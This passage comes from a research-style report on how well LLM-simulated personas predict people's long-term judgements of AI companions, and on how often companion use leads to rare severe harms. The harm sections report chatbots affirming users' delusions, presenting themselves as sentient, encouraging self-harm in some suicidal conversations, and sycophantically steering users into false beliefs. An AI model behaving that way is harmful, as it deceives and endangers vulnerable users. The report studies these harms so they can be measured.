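The models did better at showing where people differ most. Poorer people's life satisfaction varies more than richer people's, and all six models broadly reproduced this. Powdthavee divided the spread in each income group by the average spread in the same data, real or simulated, so a model that halved every group's spread would still match the real pattern. In the lowest of the ten income groups, real people's spread was about 45% above their average, and Claude Sonnet 5's was 58% above its own. In the seventh group, the figures were 15% and 17% below average. The match was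 worse in the highest group, where real people's spread was about average but Claude's was 22% above.

A simulator's ability to show which kinds of people will disagree most, even if it can't show by how much, seems to depend on having real profiles. When Powdthavee removed income from 2,000 of them, the pattern in Claude's predictions hardly changed, and altering only the stated income didn't reproduce it. The other details in poorer people's profiles apparently lead to more varied predictions. A developer who has to invent profiles of people with ten years of AI companionship would therefore also be inventing much of the pattern of which users disagree most.

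Digital twins use far more information about each person, but their answers still vary less than real people's. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then put the same new questions to the twins and the people in 19 preregistered studies. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article. Across all 164, the correlation between the twins' answers and their human counterparts' averaged 0.197, compared with 0.145 for twins built from demographics alone.

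Peng and colleagues also asked the model the same questions without giving it any personal information. On average, the full twins' answers differed from these default answers by 17.5% of the answer scale and from the real people's answers by 25.2%. The 500 answers had moved the model away from its default, but the twins were still closer to that default than to the people they simulated.

### A best guess for each person

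Some compression would occur even with a perfect model, because a description never determines what someone will say. The law of total variance splits the differences among people's answers into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)].

Here Y is a person's answer, X is the persona, and E[Y | X] is the average answer of the real people who fit that persona. The first part is how much these averages differ between personas, and the second is how much people who share a persona differ from one another.

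The guess with the smallest expected squared error is the average answer among people who fit the persona, E[Y | X]. A simulator that always gives this average keeps the variance between personas but loses the variance among people who share one. Suppose real answers have a variance of 5, and the persona explains 20% of it. The simulator's answers then have a variance of only 1. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, falls from about 2.24 to 1, or √0.20 ≈ 45% of its true size, even though the simulator makes the best possible guess from each persona.

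Powdthavee told each model to answer as the person "would most likely answer", which encouraged such guesses. Two standard regression methods, trained on real answers from the survey, also produced answers that varied less than real ones, so the problem isn't limited to language models.

It is realistic to assume that a persona explains 20% of the variance in people's answers. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) created personas for 14,000 people in the European Social Survey. The 31 facts in each persona, including 21 answers about personal values, together explained 19.2% of the variance in the real people's answers to 15 questions, most of them about social and political attitudes. The answers of the two models tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the estimated average for people with the same profile, but at only 0.28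 and 0.26 with the individual's answers.

Suppose that at 35, 60% of the people who match the 25-year-old's description would be glad they had their companion, and 40% would regret it. If the developer simulates a thousand copies of her and asks for the most likely answer each time, an accurate simulator will output "glad" every time, and none of the copies will express regret.

Drawing answers at random from the model's probabilities should make about 400 of the thousand copies express regret, but this reproduces the variation among real people only if the probabilities are right. They are often too concentrated on one answer. When Suchecki and Florès gave GPT-5-mini the same personas three times, the variance in its answers between runs was only 12% of the variance among real people that the personas don't explain.

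### What post-training does to the spread

Post-training is one reason the probabilities become so concentrated. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) followed the base model Llama 3.1 70B through the stages that turned it into the assistant Tulu 3. At each stage, the model predicted 10,000 answers from the World Values Survey.

| Stage | Answers predicted correctly | Spread (people = 1) |
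|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.22 |
| After training on example replies | 51.2% | 0.59 |
| After training on preferred replies | 49.7% | 0.64 |
| After reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.60 |

The first stage of post-training removed half the spread and barely improved accuracy. Always choosing the most common answer to each question would have scored 52.6%, better than any of the four versions. The base model's answers varied too much, so some of its diversity was probably noise. Even so, its answer distributions were closer to the real ones than any other model's in the study.

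Raising the sampling temperature doesn't restore the lost variation. Ziaei raised it from 0 to 1 in a version of Tulu whose answers had half the spread of people's. Fewer than 4% of the answers changed, and the spread rose only from 0.50 to 0.51 of the human level.

*SimBench* (2025), a set of tests for simulators, suggests that post-training does the most damage on divisive questions. Base models were generally more accurate where people disagreed, whereas post-trained models were less accurate. People will probably disagree about a decade with an AI companion. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) proposes that post-training narrows the base model's many possible voices to that of a single helpful assistant, but leaves open whether post-training simply makes the output less random.

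### Differences in the wrong places

Stereotyping makes simulated people differ from one another, but it ties their differences too closely to traits such as political views. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared real and simulated Americans' confidence in banks. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation among the real people and up to 67% among the simulated ones. For attitudes to gender roles, the figures were about 10% and 60% to 69%.

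Exaggerated persona effects can hide compression from a developer who checks only the total spread. In the study by Suchecki and Florès, ideal best guesses would have had about 44% of the spread of real people's answers (√0.192). GPT-5-mini's answers had about 78% of it and Gemini's about 93%, which is much closer to the real spread. But the extra variation came mainly from exaggerating the effects of the persona, which produced 2.4 times as much variance in GPT-5-mini's answers as in people's, and 3.2 times as much in Gemini's. On six of the 15 questions, Gemini's answers varied more than real people's did. The total amount of disagreement was almost right, but too much of it was between types of people and too little was among people of the same type.

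The models' answers also depended heavily on the persona trait closest in meaning to the question. On a question about personal responsibility for climate change, concern for nature accounted for 62% of the predictable part of GPT-5-mini's answers, compared with 25% for people. If a persona describes the 25-year-old as lonely, that detail might therefore have too much influence on answers about companionship. The simulator could portray nearly all lonely users as grateful, or nearly all as dependent, when real lonely people would be divided.

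A simulated person's opinions are also too consistent with one another. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) tested three models on three American surveys. Opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and health care for veterans, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as in real people. GPT-6.1 Sol, the most advanced of the three, did worst. A real companion user might be grateful for the comfort, resent the subscription fees and think that her friendships suffered, whereas a simulated user may be more likely to feel positive about everything or negative about everything.

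The usual ways of adding variety don't solve this. Bang and colleagues tried raising the temperature, telling the model that real people often hold mixed views, and adding life stories. These measures weakened the correlations mainly by making each simulated person answer more randomly. When researchers questioned real people twice, ten days apart, 8.1% of their answers moved to the other side of the scale's midpoint. Under these measures, people simulated with Qwen switched sides in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases. A simulated woman who regrets her AI companion on one run and praises it on the next adds to the spread of answers without representing a distinct person with a settled view.

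### How differences build up over time

Even if simulated users differed by the right amount after one month, they might differ too little after ten years. A simple model shows how:

x(t+1) = r · x(t) + shock.

Here x(t) is how far one user's opinion of her companion lies above or below the average in month t. The persistence r is the share of this difference that carries over to the next month. The shock is whatever the month adds, such as an update that spoils the companion's personality or a night when it was a great comfort. If shocks are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, the spread between users eventually settles at

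1 / √(1 − r²).

Suppose everyone starts with the same opinion, and persistence (r) is 0.95 for real users and 0.80 for simulated users. These values are illustrative because nobody has measured r for companion users.

| Months of use | Spread among real users (r = 0.95) | Spread among simulated users (r = 0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 12 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 120 | 3.2 | 1.7 |

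Once the spreads have stabilized, the typical change from one month to the next is 1.01 for real users and 1.05 for simulated ones. A developer who compared only monthly changes would see almost no difference, yet after ten years the simulated users would have about half the spread of real users. Their spread is smaller because the effects of early events fade too fast in the simulation. After a year, 54% of a bad month's effect remains for a real user (0.95¹²), but only 7% for a simulated one.

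The available tests are too short to show how much persistence real simulators have. In *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents*, Vaid and Whillans (2026) had language models rate the engagement, creativity and trust of 300 imaginary employees over six workdays. Of the 34 models they analysed, 26 reproduced the usual split between lasting differences among people and each person's day-to-day changes. But six days give a biased estimate of persistence, so they treat their estimate only as a sign of its direction.

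Other evidence is mixed on whether simulated people's persistence is too low or too high. In *Stable Personas* (2026), simulated people kept describing themselves the same way during long conversations, but observers rated them as showing their assigned traits less strongly over time. If simulated people drift towards the average like this, their persistence is too low. But when Bang and colleagues gave lasting individual traits to personas run on the model Gemma, only 0.4% of answers switched sides, compared with 8.1% for real people. Persistence that is too high would make simulated users diverge too much if the shocks were the right size.

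Simulated shocks may also have the wrong effects. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) used surveys that people had answered at different points in the COVID-19 pandemic. Telling the models the date, or what was happening at the time, did little to improve their predictions. A developer therefore can't assume that adding the decade's events to a persona will change the simulated woman as those events would change a real one.

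### Remedies, and the data they need

Best guesses leave out less of the variance when they are based on richer personal data. If the persona explained 50% of the variance instead of 20%, best guesses would have 71% of the true spread instead of 45%. The relevance of the data seems to matter more than the volume. When Zhang and Ma used digital twins to predict personality, a selection of closely related answers worked nearly as well as all the available data. Life events can also help. In the LifeMem study, simulated respondents with recorded life histories came closer to real people's diversity within groups than those with fixed profiles.

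Invented details about a person are a poor substitute for real ones. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of writing personas for survey respondents from different countries. The most detailed personas, with attributes sampled from a fixed list, usually came closest to each country's real answers. Yet they kept only 14% to 59% of the real differences between countries, perhaps partly because the list was the same for every country. Personas that gave only the country produced differences 1.8 to 5 times as large as the real ones.

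The developer can collect real data about the 25-year-old in 2026. But much of what will separate her from similar women by 2036 hasn't happened yet, so even a very full record may explain only a modest share of the variance in their later judgements.

Another remedy is to ask the model what percentage of a group would choose each answer, instead of having it play the group's members one by one. Chen, Zhu and Zheng measured the gap between predicted and real distributions on a scale where 0 means identical. In the American survey, asking for percentages reduced the gap from 0.056–0.090 to 0.011–0.023. Post-trained models are better for this task, according to *Emulate or Estimate?*, although base models may be better for playing individuals. The developer could ask for such a distribution today, but couldn't check it against anyone who has had a companion for ten years. The method also didn't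 eliminate stereotyping. Because it produces percentages rather than individuals, it can't show by itself whether the women who regret their companion at 35 are the same ones who were unhappy with it at 30.

Further training on survey answers makes predictions more accurate but can make compression worse. It raised the accuracy of Ziaei's Tulu model from 49.7% to 57.9%, but the spread of the model's answers fell from 0.64 to 0.50 times that of real people's answers, and to 0.11 times for Nigerians. Replacing some of the answers with those of a model without this alignment training raised the overall spread to 0.62, but only to 0.36 for Nigerians. Developers can't yet train a simulator on people's later judgements of AI companionship, because those answers don't exist yet.

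Giving simulated people stable individual differences is more promising, because it adds variety without making them change their minds at random. Bang and colleagues assigned each persona a level of interest in politics, priorities among six values, and lasting disagreements with their own party, such as wanting stricter bank regulation than other members do. With Qwen, this made repeated answers 95% as consistent as real people's. Opinions on unrelated issues were only 1.1 times as correlated as in real people, although a second human sample still matched the overall pattern of correlations more closely.

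For companion users, the equivalent traits might be how easily someone gets bored or how much she minds being alone. These lasting traits would also keep simulated users from all drifting back to the same average over ten years. But Bang and colleagues could draw on decades of research into how voters differ, and they adjusted the simulated answers to match real totals for the whole population and for each party. Nobody has such totals for people with ten years of AI companionship, so the developer would have to guess which traits matter and how much.

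The simplest remedy is to stretch the answers. If a simulator produces 45% of the true spread, the developer could multiply each answer's distance from the average by 2.2. However, two women with the same predicted answer would still give identical answers, and any stereotyped gap between lonely and sociable users would more than double. When Zhang and Ma adjusted twins' answers to match the real distribution, the answers correlated less with those of individual people. A regression correction improved some results, but it needed real answers from part of the sample.

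Stretching also requires the developer to know the true spread. A correction from another survey may not apply, since Powdthavee's six models lost between 24% and 60% of the spread on a single question, and on some of Suchecki and Florès's questions the simulated answers were already too spread out. The developer could use the spread among people looking back on ten years of marriage, but that would assume people differ about as much after a decade with an AI companion as after a decade with a spouse.

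## Would a simulation show the few users who are badly harmed?

Suppose an AI companion raises life satisfaction by 0.2 points on a 10-point scale for 99.9% of its users. In the other 0.1% it contributes to psychosis, a suicide attempt or financial ruin, and their satisfaction falls by 6 points. The average change is

0.999 × 0.2 − 0.001 × 6 ≈ +0.19.

If the companion harmed nobody, the average would be +0.20, so a developer who looked only at averages would hardly notice the difference. But among ten million users, 10,000 would be seriously harmed. Each of them would have followed a rare trajectory, a course of events that few people experience but that may account for much of the total harm or benefit.

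A simulation of a 35-year-old who is mildly pleased with her AI companion could be accurate for nearly every user, yet the developer would learn nothing from it about the worst risk. To judge whether a simulator produces enough breakdowns, the developer needs to know how often real users have them.

### How common are the warning signs?

The best figures come from two AI companies and one hospital. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis. Sharma and colleagues classified conversations with Claude. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched patients' notes at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee.

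| What the figure counts | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | Users active in a given week | 0.07% |
| ChatGPT users with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | Users active in a given week | 0.15% |
| ChatGPT messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania | All messages | 0.01% |
| Claude conversations with severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality | 1.5 million conversations, December 2025 | 0.076% |
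| Claude conversations with signs that such distortion had happened | The same conversations | 0.048% |
| Patients whose chatbot use worsened their psychosis, according to their notes | 215,712 mental-health patients, late 2022 to April 2026 | 0.013% |

ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users, so 0.07% would be about 560,000 people and 0.15% about 1.2 million. These people have not necessarily been diagnosed. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases. When a condition is rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases. For example, if 5 users in 10,000 have symptoms, and a detector catches 4 of them but also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the rest, it would flag about 14 people, 10 of them wrongly.

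A weekly share also doesn't measure the risk over a year or a decade. The yearly share would be 0.07% if the same people showed signs every week, and about 3.6% if they were different people each week. OpenAI did not report how much the weekly groups overlap.

The Claude figures count conversations, and one troubled user may have hundreds. The "severe" category is broader than psychosis because it includes replies that contain fabricated information as well as those that confirm a delusion. The 0.048% covers conversations in which, for example, the user had acted on a false belief. Sharma and colleagues think this figure is probably a lower bound, since transcripts miss most of what happens after a chat.

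At Vanderbilt, Bergson and colleagues found 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. They could find only cases that a clinician had written down, and they calculated their rate of 0.013% by dividing by all mental-health patients, including those who never used a chatbot. They suggest that this rate agrees with OpenAI's estimates, but the resemblance is probably a coincidence, because theirs is a share of patients over more than three years and OpenAI's are shares of one week's users or of all messages.

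*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar search of Danish psychiatric notes, which found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have been harmful. PsyPost reports that the search covered nearly 54,000 patients, so the share was about 0.07%, five times Vanderbilt's. The Danish researchers counted other possible harms as well as psychosis. One of them, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, told Neuroscience News that these cases were only "the tip of the iceberg", but he also attributed part of the rise in such notes to greater awareness among staff.

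### What can harmed users' own records add?

Moore and colleagues studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who had reported psychological harm, or whose relatives had. About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking, and the chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. After either side expressed romantic interest, the conversation went on for more than twice as long as it otherwise would have. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%.

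These logs give a developer detailed examples of how a conversation can go wrong. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because the researchers recruited people who had been harmed and excluded logs without signs of delusion. Other users may have had very similar conversations without being harmed.

*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) has the same limitation. It analysed 185 accounts of harm, about half from users and half from relatives, partners and others. Companionship was the most common reason for using the chatbot (20.0%). In the 64 cases that included a length of use, the median was 12 months. Only 32.4% of the accounts mentioned previous mental illness, and 5.9% previous psychosis. At Vanderbilt, by contrast, 25 of the 28 patients had a history of taking psychiatric medication.

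Hospital records over-represent people already known to psychiatrists. If a developer made breakdowns possible only for personas with a psychiatric history, the simulation could miss most of the kinds of people described in the 185 accounts.

### Did the chatbot cause the harm?

A person who is becoming psychotic may tell a chatbot about it, and the chatbot could make the illness worse, make no difference or help. Bergson and colleagues judged that chatbot use had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of their 28 patients and had set off new symptoms in only three, who had previously been healthy. Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, so a chatbot may be most dangerous when an illness is just beginning.

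Even a detailed case can have several causes. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his 30s whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice, but drugs had induced the episode. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, concludes that existing reports can suggest how chatbots might worsen psychosis but can't establish that they do.

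A randomised trial could establish this in principle, but it would have to be enormous. Suppose one person in 10,000 would develop psychosis in a given year without a companion, and a companion doubled the risk. Researchers would need about 235,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that people willing to join such trials may differ from other users.

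Company data are therefore a more realistic source. Moore and colleagues ask companies to share anonymised records of harmful events with independent researchers, along with borderline cases in which nobody reported harm. These cases would help researchers estimate how often a worrying conversation leads to a crisis. Researchers would still need medical outcomes and a comparison group to separate harm that chatbots cause from illness that would have developed anyway.

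### Are these harms heavy-tailed?

Losses are heavy-tailed if the probability of a loss larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. A few very large losses can then make up much of the total. For example, if the probability of losing more than x is x^(−1.2) for every x above 1, the worst-affected 1% of people bear about 46% of all losses. If the probability falls exponentially instead, they bear about 6%.

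Researchers would have to measure how badly each person in a representative sample was affected, perhaps in money lost or weeks spent in hospital, to find out which pattern fits harm from AI companions. The published rates record only whether a sign of trouble was present, so they can't show how severity is distributed. Life satisfaction can't be heavy-tailed when people rate it from 1 to 10, because the scale has a lowest score. The evidence supports calling these harms rare and severe, but not heavy-tailed in the statistical sense.

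### How a narrow spread hides bad outcomes

Variance compression alone can hide bad outcomes. In Powdthavee's comparison, the standard deviation of life satisfaction was 2.168 for real people and 0.864 for GPT-5.6 Luna's simulated ones. Suppose both groups have an average of 7 and their scores follow a normal curve. A score of 3 is then

(7 − 3) ÷ 2.168 ≈ 1.85 standard deviations below the average for real people, and

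(7 − 3) ÷ 0.864 ≈ 4.63 standard deviations below it for simulated people.

About 3% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.85 standard deviations below the average, but only about 2 in a million lie more than 4.63 below it. A developer would therefore expect about 325 of 10,000 real respondents to score below 3, and almost certainly none of 10,000 simulated ones.

The real scale has fixed ends and uses only whole numbers, so these figures are approximate. The wider curve puts about 8% of people above the maximum score of 10. If "below 3" means answering 1 or 2, cutting the curve at 2.5 is more accurate and gives about 1.9% of real people and one in 10 million simulated ones. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on the assumed curve. In the actual answers, Powdthavee found that the models were broadly right about which income groups had the most very low and very high scores but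 often wrong about how common those scores were.

Correcting the spread wouldn't necessarily make a simulation show the users who are badly harmed. Suppose one user in a thousand suffers a breakdown, and the average score in this group is 2 instead of 7. Adding the group raises the overall standard deviation only from 2.168 to 2.174, so a simulator could leave out every breakdown and still match the real spread almost perfectly.

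### Why doesn't running more simulations help?

A developer might simulate 1,000 women like the 25-year-old, see no psychosis and conclude that the risk is negligible. Statisticians have a simple check for this, called the rule of three. If each run has a probability p of producing a case, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

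If 1,000 runs produce no cases, the developer can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.3%. That is about four times OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.07% for signs of psychosis or mania. The developer would need about 4,300 runs without a case to lower the limit to OpenAI's figure, and about 23,000 to lower it to Vanderbilt's 0.013%.

Even then, the limit applies to the rate inside the simulator. It applies to real users only if the simulator gives breakdowns their true probability. The error in the developer's estimate has two parts:

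estimate − true rate = (estimate − simulator's rate) + (simulator's rate − true rate).

More runs bring the estimate closer to the simulator's rate of breakdowns, but they don't correct any error in that rate. Suppose the true rate is 0.07%, but the simulator produces a breakdown only once in 100,000 lives. Ten thousand runs would probably contain no cases, and the developer would conclude from the rule of three that the rate is below 0.03%, less than half the true rate. A million runs would contain about ten cases, and the developer would become more confident in an estimate of 0.001%, which is 70 times too low.

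News stories about chatbot-related crises could also lead a model to write too many breakdowns. The simulation may leave out some real causes of harm. The patient described by Shah and Morrin had taken drugs, and 15.7% of the 185 accounts of harm mentioned loss of sleep. A simulated user loses sleep only if the persona or the story includes it.

### Simulating vulnerable users on purpose

Researchers can start with people who are already at risk instead of waiting for a breakdown to appear by chance. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) began with 18 real cases in which a chatbot had reportedly contributed to addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis or suicide. GPT-5 identified what the chatbot had done in each case and wrote new versions with users of different ages, sexes and incomes. In one real case, a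 man became attached to a chatbot and attacked others after the service changed. In one new version of that case, a chatbot encourages a teenager's anger at caregivers who limit screen time.

This produced 2,160 scenarios, in which the user's messages grow more serious in stages taken from clinical research. The researchers ran each scenario with four models, and GPT-5-mini graded the replies. It judged that 53% made further harm less likely, 10% made no difference and 37% made it more likely.

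Every scenario was designed to become a crisis, so the 37% doesn't estimate how often chatbots harm people. The user's messages also follow a planned decline, so the simulation can't show whether a better reply would have led the user to recover. GPT-5-mini graded each reply without the earlier conversation, although a reply that seems harmless alone may be dangerous after weeks of similar ones. Theater-Stage-Judge can't show how common harm is either, because its designers chose how many highly vulnerable personas to include.

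A developer who wanted a frequency would need at least the following:

added harm = P(situation) × P(bad reply | situation) × [P(harm | bad reply) − P(harm | good reply)].

A simulation can estimate how often a chatbot replies badly in a given situation, because the chatbot under test writes real replies. Only data from real users can show how often people get into that situation and how much a bad reply raises their risk. Suppose 0.1% of users get into it each year, 37% of them receive a bad reply, and a bad reply raises the risk of serious harm by 5 percentage points. The chatbot would harm about 19 users in a million a year. If a bad reply raised the risk by only 1 point, the chatbot would harm about 4, but the simulation would produce the same results.

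More varied simulated patients can help a developer find new ways a chatbot can fail. Li and colleagues have SimAI's patients start out unaware of some of the links between their thoughts, feelings and behaviour. A conversation may bring these links out, so the same patient can develop differently each time. But this variety isn't evidence that the different outcomes occur at realistic rates.

Another option is to use real users' words. *DelusionEval* (2026) tests chatbots on conversations from 18 users who reported delusional spirals, in which a user and a chatbot build a false belief together. Recent chatbots still behaved in ways typical of these spirals. Although the users' messages are real, nobody can know how those users would have replied to a different chatbot.

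Any measured frequency can also go out of date when a company changes its model. On more than 1,000 mental-health conversations, OpenAI's automated tests rated 92% of an updated GPT-5's replies as acceptable, compared with 27% for the previous version. The conversations were chosen to be difficult, so the results don't show how much harm to users fell, but they suggest that a rate measured on one version may not apply to the next, let alone to the companion the 25-year-old will use in 2036.

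### How agreement can reinforce a false belief

A mathematical model can show how a rare trajectory might arise without inventing a detailed person. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, model a user who is unsure about one fact, such as whether vaccines are safe. In the model they are safe, but the user starts at 50%. Each round of conversation has four steps:

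1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random according to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot sees two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth.
3. With probability π, the chatbot is sycophantic and makes whichever claim best supports what she just said, even if it is false. Otherwise it truthfully reports one of the two pieces, chosen at random.
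4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. She assumes that the chatbot is impartial.

Each claim multiplies or divides the user's odds that the falsehood is true by 1.5 (0.6 ÷ 0.4). She must hear 12 more claims for it than against it to become 99% sure, which takes odds of 99 to 1 (1.5¹¹ ≈ 86 and 1.5¹² ≈ 130). An impartial chatbot would lead fewer than 1% of users that far by chance. A sycophantic chatbot creates a feedback loop, because each false claim makes the user more likely to voice the false opinion, which the chatbot then supports again.

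Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of π. The share of users who became 99% sure of the falsehood rose clearly even when only a tenth of the replies were sycophantic, and reached half when all of them were. Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced but didn't eliminate the problem, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to mention. Warning users about sycophancy also helped. Warned users were most at risk from moderately sycophantic chatbots, because constant sycophancy was easier to detect.

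The model shows that a user could reason correctly from what she believes about a chatbot and still end up badly misled. Chandra and colleagues also suggest that real people could resist no better than their ideal reasoner. That is doubtful, because a chatbot couldn't mislead someone who ignored everything it said, although she wouldn't learn anything from it either.

The model can't show how often people spiral, because Chandra and colleagues chose plausible but arbitrary numbers and their simulated user has no friends, newspapers or doctor to correct her. Being 99% sure of one false claim also isn't psychosis. A clinical delusion resists contrary evidence, but the simulated user would change her mind if she received enough of it.

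Real conversations provide some evidence of a similar loop. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) found that a statistical model in which users and chatbots influence each other fitted the logs that Moore and colleagues describe much better than a model without the chatbot's influence on the user. But the logs contain about 390,000 messages, enough to detect even a weak influence. Because they all come from harmed users, they can help a developer check whether a simulated spiral develops realistically, but not how many users should enter one.

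### What about rare large benefits?

A few users may also benefit greatly. A companion might prevent a suicide, or give an isolated person enough confidence to leave an abusive partner. A simulator that understates how much people differ would miss these users too. With the same two normal curves and an average of 7, about 12% of real people would rate their lives a 10, compared with 0.2% of simulated people.

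The published evidence on benefits mostly concerns averages. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which a therapy chatbot reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders compared with a waiting list. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that early meta-analyses found potential for treatment. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on chatbot safety, says many benefits are real but warns that a minority of users drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. None of these sources gives a rate for life-changing benefits, and averages can't show it, because an average gain of 0.2 points could mean that everyone gained a little or that 4% of people gained 5 points each.

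The same standard should apply to benefits as to harms. A user's message that her companion saved her life is evidence that such a benefit is possible, but not that she would have died without it. Simulating a thousand grateful users wouldn't show how many real ones there are. Large benefits may be even harder to count than severe harms, because a hospital can record a suicide attempt but not one that was prevented. To estimate how many attempts companions prevent, researchers would have to compare attempts among similar people who do and don't use them.

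## What can long-term users of Replika and Xiaoice tell us?

Some people have already used older AI companions for several years. Their opinions are partial ground truth. They are real judgements made after long use, but they are about weaker products and come from a small, unusual group. A developer could use them to check whether a simulator is at all reliable before asking it about the 25-year-old in 2036.

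### Two products that kept changing

Microsoft launched Xiaoice in China in May 2014. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) puts its claimed number of users at 660 million. Anyone who has talked to it since the launch has had an AI companion for more than twelve years. These earliest users may still not be the best people to ask, because they started three years before researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

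Papers by Xiaoice's developers follow individual users only briefly. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018) describes one man who spent his first session trying out features. Within two weeks he was discussing a manga he liked, and by the fourth week he was asking for advice about his life. After about nine weeks and 71 sessions, he turned to Xiaoice first whenever he needed someone to talk to. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) describes a 31-minute chat in which a tired woman cheers up, a judgment based partly on Xiaoice's own emotion detector.

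Developers naturally choose examples that show their product working, and neither paper reports what the user in its example thought a year later. A man who talks to a chatbot more each week could be making a friend or becoming dependent. The study of Chinese women on the forum Douban, described earlier, helps explain why people choose AI partners, but it doesn't cover how Xiaoice's first users now judge that choice.

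The independent studies below concern Replika, which the company Luka launched in 2017. *My AI Friend* (Brandtzaeg, Skjuve and Følstad, 2022) reports that it was using OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 in 2020. *Before and After Lockdown* (Lopez Torres, 2023) found that some users looked up synonyms to avoid keywords that set off canned replies. Replika also forgot what people told it, though one user liked this because they could confide in it without awkwardness later.

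In early 2023, Luka offered a more capable language model. Most of the participants who tried it were unimpressed, and one compared it to customer service. So a developer can't assume that the 25-year-old will be happier than Replika's early users just because her companion is more fluent and remembers more.

### Asking the same people again

*My chatbot companion* (2021) reports interviews with 18 people who had become friends with Replika. They felt it had improved their wellbeing, but its effects on the rest of their social lives were mixed, and some felt stigma. They often talked to it less once the relationship had settled, yet still valued it. The study did not include people who tried Replika and felt no attachment.

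Skjuve's doctoral thesis, *A Qualitative Exploration of Human–Chatbot Relationship Development* (2025), also followed new users to see relationships begin. It followed 25 through repeated interviews and 28 through questionnaires, with some people in both groups. The relationships took different paths, apparently depending on benefits such as self-reflection and drawbacks such as technical faults. This seems to be the three-month study from which Brandtzaeg and colleagues drew 19 people for their own interviews. The questioning was frequent enough to catch early changes of mind, but three months is no longer than the longest controlled studies mentioned earlier.

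Lopez Torres came closest to recording users' later judgements at a known interval. She interviewed 20 Replika users in spring 2022 and followed up with them from spring 2023. At the first interview, their relationships had lasted nine months on average and up to four years. She reports that 16 of the 20 kept their companions after the pandemic. Half of these used them less but found them just as significant, while the other half reported that both use and significance had declined.

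The figure of 16 is less reliable than it looks. Her dissertation, *Authenticity In The Age Of AI* (2024), explains that 12 people agreed to a second interview, one replied by email that they had deleted their account, and the other seven did not answer. To reach 16, she must have counted at least four of the people who never replied, perhaps based on what they said in 2022.

The individual accounts are more informative than the total. One participant credited the companion with helping them come out as trans. By 2023 they felt that changes to the app had left it "completely lobotomized", but they kept paying out of loyalty. A woman whose companion had supported her for almost five years decided to distance herself from it. Another described her change of mind as a spell breaking, because she now saw the commercial system behind the relationship. The person who had deleted their account wrote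 that "a clean break seemed best" but still felt a loss.

Most of these users' judgments depended on what Luka, Replika's developer, had done. Participants who gave up their companions blamed technical limits and changes to the app more than a busier social life. A simulator that models only the user's personality and circumstances would miss the main reason they gave for stopping.

The same person can also report a large benefit and a serious harm, and a single satisfaction score would show neither. *Digital Companionship* (2025), an interview study of ChatGPT and Replika users, includes a 40-year-old woman who had struggled for years to leave her home because of a visible disability. She credited Replika with helping her overcome this, but also described a traumatic roleplay with lasting effects.

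### Two years of Reddit posts

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied far more people by reading what they wrote on Reddit instead of questioning them. They found Replika users by searching the app's main forum for phrases such as "my Replika", then collected everything these users had posted on Reddit in the year before and the year after their first post or comment on a Replika forum.

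The team matched 1,984 Replika users with three comparison groups: people who posted about other chatbots, people who posted about voice assistants, and people who posted about neither. The matching took account of how much people posted, which words they used and how distressed they already sounded. The effect they estimated was

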